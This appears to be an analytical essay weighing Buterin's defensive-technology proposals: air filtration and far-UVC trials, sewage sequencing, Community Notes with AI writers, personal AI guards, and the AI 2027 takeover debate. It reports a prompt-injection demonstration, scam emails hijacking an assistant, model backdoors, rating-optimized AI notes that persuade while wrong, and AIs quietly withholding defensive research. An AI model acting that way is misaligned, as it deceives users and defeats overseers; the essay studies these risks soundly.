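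In theory, far-UVC is much more powerful than a filter. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on airborne bacteria in which similar lamps were as effective as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Even the lower figure would cut the virus in the American classrooms more than elevenfold. Outside test chambers, *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) found a large reduction in mouse norovirus in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. The light can produce ozone and fine particles, so rooms with lamps still need fresh air. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigated this problem in a small conference room.

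A reusable respirator is a rubber mask with replaceable filters that seals against the face. It cleans the air for one person, wherever that person goes, and needs no electricity or permission from a landlord. It can also be stored for years until an outbreak starts. But it leaks if it doesn't fit, and it can't protect someone who has taken it off to eat.

### Results from care homes and schools

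The largest trial of air filters in care homes found no clear reduction in infections. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English homes to receive filters in bedrooms and shared rooms or to continue as usual. Residents with filters had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The filters might therefore have prevented about a third of infections or none, but they very probably didn't prevent half.

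Staff reported that the filters were nearly always on, but the bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and each cleaned only a third as much air as one of the American classroom purifiers. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have tolerated more noise and cold air. They also suggest that most infections in care homes may spread by touch or at close range, which is plausible where staff wash, dress and feed people. Nobody measured the air, so the trial can't show whether the air stayed dirty or residents caught their infections in other ways.

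A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, had a more hopeful but inconclusive result. Infections occurred in 25% of residents with a purifier in their room and 34% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance among 135 people.

Conventional ultraviolet light has done about as well as filters. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues switched lamps on and off in the shared areas of four Australian care homes over more than two years. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 9% higher. An analysis of the weekly trend found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2%. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers,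 2026) emphasizes this second result, but it deserves less weight because the researchers added the analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial.

One study of far-UVC lamps found a very large benefit, but the result is hard to believe. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish care homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Residents of the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. In the home with more lamps, the reduction was 31% and could have been chance. If the light were responsible, the home with more lamps should have done at least as well. The home with the better result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The researchers didn't assign the homes at random, and their affiliations include the company that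 makes the lamps. They call the results preliminary.

Better evidence may come from a three-year Canadian trial, described in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, that compares far-UVC lamps with identical-looking lamps that give only visible light. Future lamps could also be brighter than the Danish ones, which kept to the old exposure limit. According to *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, an American professional body has raised its limit for the eyes about sevenfold and its limit for skin even further.

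School results are mixed too. Lau and colleagues randomly assigned 317 Nebraska classrooms to purifiers with filters or to purifiers that only blew air. Classrooms with filters had fewer absences due to illness in fall and spring but hardly any fewer in winter, and overall attendance didn't improve. Sun and colleagues, who also used sham purifiers, found viruses in 524 of 532 air samples. Rooms with real filters had about one fewer kind of virus in the air, but the trial was too small to tell whether the filters reduced children's exposure to high levels of virus.

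*Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 publications and concludes that ventilation and filtration reduce the risk of infection. But only five of the publications were intervention studies, and the mathematical models tended to show larger effects than the measurements.

Clean air might still work in a pandemic. People touch each other less in offices, trains and restaurants than in care homes, and nobody has run a trial of cleaning the air across a whole city. But the evidence so far supports modest benefits from a few portable machines, and the case for very large benefits rests on physics and laboratory work.

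### Reading the genes in sewage

Most laboratory tests for viruses look for a known virus. PCR, the method behind the standard Covid test, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so somebody has to know part of the sequence beforehand. Buterin therefore wants cities to use untargeted sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample.

1. Technicians collect sewage, or draw air through a filter for several hours, and extract the genetic material.
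2. A machine reads millions of short fragments, most of them from bacteria, people and food.
3. Software compares the fragments with databases of known organisms and joins overlapping ones into longer sequences.
4. It reports any sequence that resembles a dangerous virus, or that matches nothing known and becomes more common from week to week.

Conventional programs can do the comparing and counting. AI would help most with the sequences that match nothing, which are far too numerous for biologists to study one by one. A model trained on many genomes may be able to estimate which of them come from a virus that infects people. If a national system examined a million unfamiliar sequences a week and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, its staff would have ten false alarms a week to investigate. At one in a thousand, they would have a thousand, and they would soon let another program decide which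 to ignore.

People can check an alarm from genetic surveillance without trusting the system that raised it, because the alarm comes with a genetic sequence. Any well-equipped laboratory, including one in a rival country, can use the sequence to make an ordinary PCR test and look for the virus in fresh sewage and in patients. Checking takes time, but the delay does less harm than it would in computer security. If infections double every three days, they double once during a three-day check, whereas an attack on a network may be over before anyone has read the warning.

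It is much harder to check that no alarm means no virus. Health agencies could secretly add a harmless artificial sequence to some samples and see whether the system reports it, as DARPA did when it planted flaws in programs to test software scanners. This would reveal a system that had stopped working, but not a blind spot that the agencies hadn't thought to test.

Without the AI, laboratories could still watch for known viruses and their relatives, and doctors could still report clusters of strange illness, but they would probably raise the alarm later. At the same rate of doubling, noticing a virus when it has infected one person in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 means noticing it about ten days later. These methods would be weakest against a virus that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Buterin argues that widespread sequencing would make it very hard for such a virus to reach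 the whole world unnoticed, but he doesn't say how many cities would have to take part.

An alarm also has to lead to action. Buterin wants sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can stay home. The closest thing to a trial of this idea had an ambiguous result. In *Respiratory Outbreak Mitigation With Point-of-Care Testing in Long-Term Care*, Kandel, Oriotis and colleagues (2026) gave ten Toronto nursing homes a machine that could return PCR results within 35 minutes, while ten others sent samples to an outside laboratory. The homes with machines did not have fewer or smaller outbreaks. But they tested about twice as often and so found cases the others missed, which makes the comparison unreliable. Their residents did start influenza treatment sooner and went to the emergency department less often. Staff mostly tested people who already had symptoms, so the trial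 provides little evidence about sensors that detect infection earlier.

### Vaccines that AI designs

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless copy of part of a virus so that it can recognize the virus later. AI can help choose which part to copy and propose molecules that keep the right shape. Technicians then make the vaccine, and the patient's immune system provides the protection. A factory with the instructions could keep producing doses without the AI.

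As with other medicines, researchers can test the vaccine in a trial without understanding its design, but the trial usually takes most of the time. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Faster design would have saved very little of that time. AI could help more by designing a vaccine that works against many related viruses, because researchers could test it before an outbreak. People would also need the AI less often, since they wouldn't need it for every new strain.

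Buterin would like to go much faster. In a passage of his reply to *AI 2027* that he labels science fiction, he imagines an automatic pipeline that turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting the immune system. The instructions would be ready for immediate use, which leaves no time for a trial, people's main way of checking the design. He also imagines a wearable device that makes and injects protective substances as its owner needs them. That would be an extreme form of run-time use of AI, since the owner would rely on it to choose what goes into her blood. Regulators already allow a middle course for influenza, where manufacturers update a familiar vaccine each year without repeating the large trials. This works because people tested the basic product long ago and each update changes little.

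### Multiplying the layers

In his July 2025 essay, Buterin estimates that several defenses together could reduce the spread of airborne diseases "by perhaps 10-20x". He suggests a factor of 4 from better air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they should quarantine, and 1.5 from strengthening the immune defenses of the nose and lungs, for a combined factor of 18.

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Suppose each case would normally infect 15 others, within the usual range for measles. All three layers together would divide that by 18, to about 0.83. A hundred cases would then lead to 83 more, then 69, and the outbreak would die out after about 600 cases in all.

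Without testing, the remaining layers would reduce transmission by a factor of only 4 × 1.5 = 6, and each case would infect 2.5 others. A hundred cases would lead to 250 new ones, then 625, and the tenth round of infections would include almost a million people.

Better air alone could shrink an outbreak of a less contagious disease. If each case normally infects three others, roughly as with the first strain of Covid, better air brings that number down to 0.75. The table shows results for both diseases, including what happens if better air reduces transmission by a factor of only 1.5.

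| Defenses in place | Very contagious disease | Less contagious disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| Air (4), testing (3) and immunity (1.5) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Air (4) and immunity (1.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Air (4) alone | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Weaker air (1.5), testing (3) and immunity (1.5) | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| Weaker air (1.5) and immunity (1.5) | 6.7 | 1.3 |

If Buterin is right about clean air, a city could stop the less contagious disease with equipment that needs no analysis. If the weaker figure is more accurate, the city needs testing even for that disease. Testing for a new virus also requires someone to find it and work out its sequence, and AI is most likely to be used at this stage. Once the sequence is known, the tests are ordinary chemistry.

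All three factors are Buterin's rough guesses. The English care home trial doesn't measure transmission directly, but it doesn't support a fourfold reduction from portable filters. The immunity factor refers to a treatment that doctors can't yet prescribe. His claim that the layers would stop even measles holds only in the upper part of his range, because at a tenfold reduction each case in the example would still infect 1.5 others.

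Multiplying the factors is also correct only if each layer removes the same share of infections whether or not the others are present. Suppose that, of the 15 people a case infects, 12 catch the disease in public places and three at home. Clean air in public buildings reduces the 12 to 0.75, which leaves 3.75 infections, a fourfold cut. Quarantine alone reduces the 12 to two, which leaves five, a threefold cut. Together they reduce public infections to about 0.1, but the three at home remain, so the total falls by a factor of 4.8, not the 12 obtained by multiplying four by three. Even with stronger immunity, each case would still infect about two others. In this example, filters and respirators at home would help more than further improvements to public buildings.

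### The time and money it takes to install them

Passive defenses protect people only where somebody has installed them. If better air reduces transmission fourfold, but only in the places where half of infections occur, it prevents 37.5% of all infections and reduces overall transmission by a factor of 1.6. Even the less contagious disease in the example would keep spreading.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, including electricity and replacements, or about £154 million for every care home in England. They advise homes against buying them because the trial found no benefit. Installation also causes practical problems. Noakes and colleagues dropped plans to test ultraviolet light as well as filters because there was no guidance on using the devices in schools. The Danish researchers turned off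 the bedroom lamps at night because their purple glow could disturb sleep, and found during the trial that a few lamps had come unplugged.

Buterin admits that people are "slow and lazy" about installing air filters and ultraviolet lamps today. But *AI 2027* describes an AI that covers fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, and he argues that in such a world the second-strongest AI could surely install some filters and lamps. This is a fair answer to that scenario, but it doesn't help a city that wants protection next year. It also makes people depend on AI for the installation, though only until the work is done.

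A city that needs protection quickly could buy respirators for essential workers while it improves its buildings. Stockpiled respirators require no construction, although someone has to check that they fit and that the rubber hasn't degraded. They might keep hospitals and power stations running during the weeks when laboratories are still developing a test.

### Whether attackers keep the advantage

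Biology may favor attackers no matter how well people prepare. A virus copies itself and travels with its hosts, while defenders have to buy every filter and persuade every building owner to install them. An attacker can also choose when and where to strike.

The best reply is that general defenses leave attackers with fewer options. Unlike a vaccine, which works against particular viruses, a filter or respirator works against anything carried on particles in the air, so defenders don't have to guess which pathogen is coming. The reply's serious limit is that it covers only airborne diseases, though these are among the hardest to control by other means.

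Buterin also argues that defenses could deter an attack. He accepts that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous even with all the defenses he proposes. But he thinks an AI already in a powerful position wouldn't risk an attack with a high chance of even partly failing, since the survivors would know what it had tried to do. Whether that would be enough to survive a hostile superintelligence is part of the wider dispute over *AI 2027*. The argument is weaker against a small group of people who want to do harm and don't expect to live, because a partial success might satisfy them, so the defenses have to actually stop their attack.

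The main alternative is to stop attackers before they begin, by watching everyone who could make a dangerous pathogen. Buterin compares the choice to one between giving the sheep armor and hunting down all the wolves, and he prefers the armor. Watching everyone would require a powerful central authority and probably a lot of AI to analyze the data, and a hostile AI could take over the system. Someone who thinks filters and lamps can't do enough may still conclude that some of this surveillance is necessary, and the case for it will be harder to reject if the far-UVC trials also produce null results.

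## Community Notes and personal AI guards against deception

Somebody has to judge whether a social media post is misleading, because no test can settle the question the way genetic sequencing can confirm an unfamiliar virus. In Community Notes, one of Buterin's favorite information defenses, volunteers make that judgment by voting on notes, many of which AI now writes. Buterin also wants everyone to have a personal AI that examines messages and claims for them. As this AI gets better at detecting deception, its owner will find it harder to tell when it is wrong.

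### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers on X propose short notes that add context to a post, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the published formula:

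predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how much more readily a particular rater does so. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is large when a note suits the rater's side. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, reflects the support that these other terms don't explain. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. It isn't given the raters' politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoints it infers closely match left and right.

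In this invented example, *μ* is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (so *i*ᵤ is 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The same 100 people, 80 on the left and 20 on the right, rate two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Total helpful ratings | 80 | 70 |
| Slant (*f*ₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
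| Helpfulness score (*i*ₙ) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the votes. The note's slant explains most of its support. Note B has no slant, so its score has to account for its 70% support in each camp. If X displayed notes that scored above 0.2, readers would see note B but not note A, although note A got more votes.

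The software also pulls every score toward zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings. If the pull equaled five extra ratings at the average value, note B's score after *n* ratings would be 0.3 × *n*/(*n* + 5), or 0.15 after five ratings and 0.29 after 100. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

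The formula measures agreement rather than truth, so it hides a correct note that one camp resents and shows a false one that appeals to both. The record is still fairly good. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, cite a study of notes about Covid and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, though it came out before AI began writing notes. Because X publishes the code and the ratings, outsiders can recalculate the scores and check that the company hasn't interfered.

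### AI as the main author

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. By mid-November, the most prolific contributor was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, as Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator.

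Most of this output now comes from the Community Writer, which X built on its language model, Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared.

1. It collects posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok in public whether a post is true.
2. A model predicts which of these posts will end up with a note that raters find helpful, and the system drops most of the unpromising ones.
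3. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on Community Notes data, search for evidence and draft notes.
4. Other models reject drafts that they expect raters to dislike.
5. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three if it seems likely to fail.

Human votes still decide which notes appear, but AI is used to predict those votes at nearly every step. X also lets AI writers submit more notes if they predict the votes well. Each writer's score is the number of its notes that raters find helpful minus the number they reject, divided by its total number of notes. An AI writer that scores 10% may submit up to 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit up to 500.

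This is uncomfortably close to the training in Christiano's story, where AI systems learned to produce whatever people would approve of. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warn that models optimized for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive, seemingly neutral and wrong. Such models could also assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim, so a rater who checked the links might still miss the error. Regular audits of a random sample of AI notes by professional fact-checkers would show whether highly rated notes were still accurate.

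The arrangement also creates provider dependence, since one company owns the platform and supplies the AI that writes half its visible corrections. The team has published the Community Writer's code and says the Community Writer follows the same rules as outside AI writers. Outside writers could take over some of the work, but only 19 AI accounts were still active when the team did its study, and some of those belonged to the company.

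### Comparing AI notes with human ones

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI notes were much better, because AI writers could write only about posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about anything, including obscure posts that hardly anyone would see or rate.

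Li and Bakker removed much of this difference by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same set of posts. This time the human notes did better: 18.0% were displayed, compared with 13.1% of the AI's. But when a post received both kinds of note, the human one came first about two-thirds of the time, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings to the AI's 22. Because the formula penalizes notes with few ratings, a late note can do worse than an earlier one even if the people who see it like it more.

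To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%. So the AI had a real but small advantage, at least in the volunteers' opinion. Li and Bakker had previously written with X's staff in favor of AI note writers, but the ratings they used here are public, so others can reanalyze them.

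Raters complained most often that AI notes weren't needed. In one of R Street's examples, the AI correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's AI note writer also took jokes and satire literally, and it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. That last weakness is serious because fake images and videos are among the things d/acc most needs to defend against, though better detection tools might fix it.

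### Writers who leave and raters who don't turn up

X's own figures suggest that AI notes are replacing some human ones, although its team says they only add to them. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026, so there were 186 for every 100 a year earlier. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, it wrote about 97 of those 186 and everyone else wrote 89. Some of the 89 came from other AI writers, so human notes would have fallen by more than a tenth. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months.

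It is less clear that AI is driving people away. R Street Institute found that people kept proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes in its first month to 8,109 in February. Indicator reported an 8.4% fall in the number of people writing notes each month, but the number of Japanese contributors grew in 2025 as the worldwide community shrank. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) puts human contributions to published notes far below their past peaks, but also points out that X may have introduced AI writers because people were already losing interest.

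Raters are probably the scarcer resource. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings and therefore practically no chance of appearing. AI has eased this shortage in one respect. Raters cast 304 votes on AI notes for each one that X displayed, compared with 908 for human notes, according to R Street. But they also marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

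Writing more notes won't help if nobody wants to rate them. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that people write as many notes about claims that are hard to check as about easy ones, but raters tend to ignore notes on the hard claims, so fewer of those notes appear. Notes that AI and people write together also attract few raters. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), these notes get a median of five raters, about half of what a note needs, and only 1.8% earn a helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

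Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with the human rater deciding which made the better argument. This could make hard claims less tedious to check. It would also bring AI into the only part of the process that people still do by themselves, and raters who got used to it might find it difficult to judge a note without it.

For now, X could still run Community Notes without AI, as it did for more than four years. In June, 59% of the posts with a displayed note had one written by AI. If the AI writers disappeared, at most that share of such posts would go without a note. The share would probably be smaller, because people had also proposed notes on some of those posts and would presumably write notes on others. Existing notes would remain, but misleading posts appear every day, so X would need to keep enough people practiced at writing and rating notes.

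### A guard that answers to its owner

Community Notes can't help with a private message, because no crowd sees it. Even on public posts, notes that got a verdict in R Street's data typically waited about six hours for it. Someone on the phone with a scammer who is posing as their grandson and asking for money needs help immediately.

Buterin points to Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on the user's own phone, as an early example of what he wants. He would like such apps to become more powerful, more personal and more firmly under the user's control. Message Checker's functions include checking web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. An ordinary program or a person can compare a link or an address with a list of known frauds, but assessing a new rumor takes more judgment, because someone has to weigh evidence and decide which sources to believe.

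He admits that getting everyone to use them would be very hard. In *AI 2027*, though, the decisions that matter fall within a single election cycle, so he thinks it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and programmers at key companies. This makes the plan more practical, but it leaves the public, who elect the politicians, exposed.

Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes his own, more modest system, which runs the open-weight model Qwen3.5:35B on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. He wanted to avoid "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". He usually runs the model in a sandbox where it can see only the files he has chosen. A separate program lets the model read his email and Signal messages and send messages to him, but the model can't write to anyone else until he confirms the message in a window on his screen.

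The confirmation protects Buterin from his own assistant, because a stranger's email might contain hidden instructions that make the model send scams to his contacts or reveal his secrets. When he tested the program with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time and warned him to reconsider the second time. He kept the confirmation anyway because future attacks may be subtler.

For risky actions in general, he recommends requiring approval from both the person and the model, with a slow and inconvenient way for the person to overrule the model. He reasons that they make different mistakes. People get distracted and don't study databases of past scams, while models are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. If each misses one scam in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 100 gets past both. But if the person habitually approves whatever the model approves, one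 in ten gets through.

This part of the system depends only slightly on AI. Buterin can read a message and decide whether to send it even if the model is broken. For an Ethereum wallet, he suggests letting the AI spend up to $100 a day without asking, which limits the loss if it makes a mistake. The user can still check the AI's work because they only have to decide whether they want to send this to this person.

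### When the owner can't judge the guard

A guard that tells its owner what to believe is much harder to check. Suppose the owner reads a well-written article arguing that a new vaccine is dangerous, and the guard tells her that the article is manipulative and its statistics are misleading. If she understands the statistics, she hardly needs the guard. Otherwise she has to choose between two arguments, both of which an AI may have written, and the guard's is more convincing mainly because she already trusts it.

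Running the model locally keeps a company from cutting her off, reading her messages or quietly replacing the model with a version that favors advertisers. But she still needs the model every time she meets a doubtful claim, so this is a pure case of run-time use of AI. If she has stopped practicing her own judgment, she may be worse at judging claims without the model than she was before she had it, much as the Polish doctors seemed to do worse when their AI was off.

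Local models also leave some dependence on providers. A user's copy will keep working, but manipulators will change their methods, and few organizations can train a good replacement. Buterin also worries about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer trains into a model to appear only in response to some trigger. He stresses that almost all open models are only open-weight, so users don't get everything that went into making them and can't rule out a backdoor by reading the code.

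A guard also has to read what the manipulator writes, which gives the manipulator a chance to attack it. Buterin cites a demonstration in which researchers from the security firm HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, to summarize some web pages. One malicious page caused it to download and run a program. Even inside a sandbox, a guard hijacked this way could give its owner bad advice.

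Buterin also imagines an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than the persuader, but the model on his laptop gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers, when it is 2,768. It also failed at a difficult cryptographic programming task that Claude then solved in one attempt. He concedes that local AI is far too weak for many of the tasks he cares about and proposes using remote models carefully, for example by hiding who is asking and removing private details from the question. These precautions protect his privacy but don't ensure that a company's model acts in his interest.

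The guard may not need to match the persuader's skill at argument, however, if it can notice that a message demands secrecy or immediate payment and advise its owner to wait. That should work better against fraud than against propaganda, which doesn't depend on urgency. The owner can also learn how well the guard detects fraud, since she eventually finds out whether the "grandson" was real. She may never find out whether a claim about history or foreign policy was true, and a guard that is reliable about scams could still have a political slant.

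### More guards and the power to switch

As his main safeguard, Buterin wants many groups to maintain open-source models for detecting scams, each with different principles, so that users can choose among them. A person could also run several at once and treat disagreement as a reason to be careful. As with Community Notes, agreement among guards that often disagree is better evidence than agreement among near copies. If three guards each missed one manipulation in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one in 1,000, but models with similar training may share flaws.

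Open models also let people other than the owner check a guard. A consumer organization could send each guard thousands of messages, some honest and some deceptive, and publish the results. It would need to know which messages were deceptive, and to keep the messages secret so that developers couldn't train on them. This would work well for fraud and plain factual errors, but for disputed political claims, people would first have to agree on the right answers.

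For public claims, human votes can still decide the verdict. Instead of giving only its own assessment, a personal AI guard could show its owner that people from opposing camps both found a correction helpful. This leaves the decision with people only if the voters judge for themselves. If every voter first consults a guard and most guards run on the same model, the agreement that the Community Notes formula finds between camps will reflect little more than that model's output.

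Being able to switch guards helps when a guard gets worse in ways its owner can see. Someone who keeps her files and message history on her own computer, as Buterin does, can change models without losing them, so she isn't tied to one supplier. But switching doesn't help much with faults she can't see, and it could make matters worse. If people leave guards that contradict them for guards that flatter them, as in Davidson's pessimistic scenario, competition will reward flattery.

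### Whether the help lasts

The best field evidence that outside help limits deception comes from notes on public posts. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and one by Chuai and colleagues, which found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes roughly doubled the odds that users would delete a misleading post. People wrote the notes in these studies, so the effect of AI notes can only be inferred from them. AI notes might work about as well, since readers would see the same kind of text in the same place.

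These figures show that people share a misleading post less when a correction is attached, but not that the same readers become better at recognizing the next misleading post, which may have no note. Readers could learn from a correction what to look for, or they could start to assume that any post without a note is accurate.

A trial of personal guards could separate these effects as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did. Researchers would test how well people tell true claims from false ones before they have a guard, while they use it and some time after they lose it. The tests should include claims the guard gets wrong, because people who reject good advice need a different remedy from people who accept bad advice. If people did better afterward than before, using the guard would have trained their judgment as well as protecting them, and society would depend on it less over time.

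A guard could make that more likely if it were designed to ask its owner for her opinion before giving its own, then point to the sentence or source she overlooked. This would be slower than a red warning label, and many people would turn it off. Against fraud, at least, they would still have some defenses that need no AI, such as calling the grandson back on his usual number or waiting a day before sending the money.

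## The dispute over AI 2027 and whether defenses built by AI can be trusted

Someone who stops trusting her personal AI guard can switch to another only if a trustworthy one exists, and in *AI 2027* none does. The most powerful AIs in that scenario are hostile, and by the time people need protection from them, those AIs do nearly all the world's research, including research on protection.

Buterin's July 2025 reply to the AI 2027 scenario set off a long argument about whether d/acc could work under such conditions. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. Other AI safety researchers joined in, and some defended Buterin on particular points.

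### The ending in dispute

Kokotajlo and Lifland first wrote an ending to *AI 2027* in which the companies keep racing, and later added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Buterin disputes the racing ending. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain and the government wrongly believe that the company has aligned its AIs. OpenBrain's AIs and those of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, end up working together, and a system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

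Buterin accepts the rapid progress in AI 2027 for the sake of argument but disputes the final step. He points out that the scenario expects cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet people face the attack with roughly the defenses they have today. He thinks better defenses could work, but only if physical security is run by local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control, Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

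He considers the first condition uncertain and thinks pessimists give up on the other two too easily. On hacking, he notes that the scenario's leading AI runs as 100 million copies that think 2,400 times as fast as a person. If those copies can't write software without serious flaws, he argues, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. In the 2028 he imagines, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. The new technologies arrive, but nearly all the AIs that develop them belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent. The 100 million expert programmers work for the attacker, and there is no separate group of defenders who could keep up.

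The two men also set different standards for success. Buterin would settle for defenses good enough to deter an attack. Kokotajlo admits that real events would probably be messier than his story and that preparation could prevent a sudden, total victory, but he denies that preparation could win the war that followed. Even if France had an unhackable power grid, it would still face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies together.

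### Armor for the sheep

Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves" partly for political reasons. He argues that hunting the wolves would require one dominant power to watch everyone, which a world of rival powers lacks.

Kokotajlo would also prefer armor but thinks it is sometimes unavailable. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody knows how to make every person impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is in the same category. He says weaker AIs might be misaligned without causing disaster, but the most powerful ones at any time have to be aligned.

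The comparison with murder only partly supports Kokotajlo's argument. Police can catch murderers because they are much stronger than any one murderer, but in *AI 2027* the dangerous AIs are stronger than everyone trying to stop them. By then, hunting them down fails as badly as defending against them. Kokotajlo's real aim is to stop anyone from building such an AI, which is compatible with building defenses in case somebody does.

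Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on much else. Kokotajlo accepts Buterin's warning against building one dominant AI and hoping that it stays aligned, and he agrees that hostility to open-source AI is becoming riskier. He wants international coordination to regulate advanced AI development, with about as much central power as the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a commenter who had studied political science, objected that the Council's five permanent members can each veto its resolutions and that two of them, China and the United States, are racing each other.

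Buterin favors a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware. He insists it should bind armed forces too, because he regards military and related organizations as the main source of risk. Some of the d/acc technology for securing hardware against hackers would also help inspectors verify the treaty.

### How an AI could neglect the work that matters

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Buterin's new defenses would come from AI, and that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. If a defense hindered them, those AIs could fail to invent it or could produce a poor version.

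People can detect poor versions of some defenses more easily than others. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI that creates a deadly virus and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one. The trick wouldn't work with an ordinary air filter, which can't distinguish one virus from another. It might work with a pocket virus tester, because its maker decides which genetic sequences it recognizes. The maker of a software scanner could likewise design it to miss a particular flaw. Defenses that work without distinguishing one threat from another are therefore harder to sabotage, even when an AI designs them.

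Neglect by an AI is harder to notice. Tom Davidson, who argued earlier that aligned AI might govern better than people, wondered whether the AIs could hold back defensive research without being detected. Kokotajlo thought they easily could, because OpenBrain and its AIs could fund all sorts of impressive d/acc projects and leave out the few that would prevent a takeover. He expected people to disagree about which projects were important, so the omissions would not prove that the AIs were holding back research.

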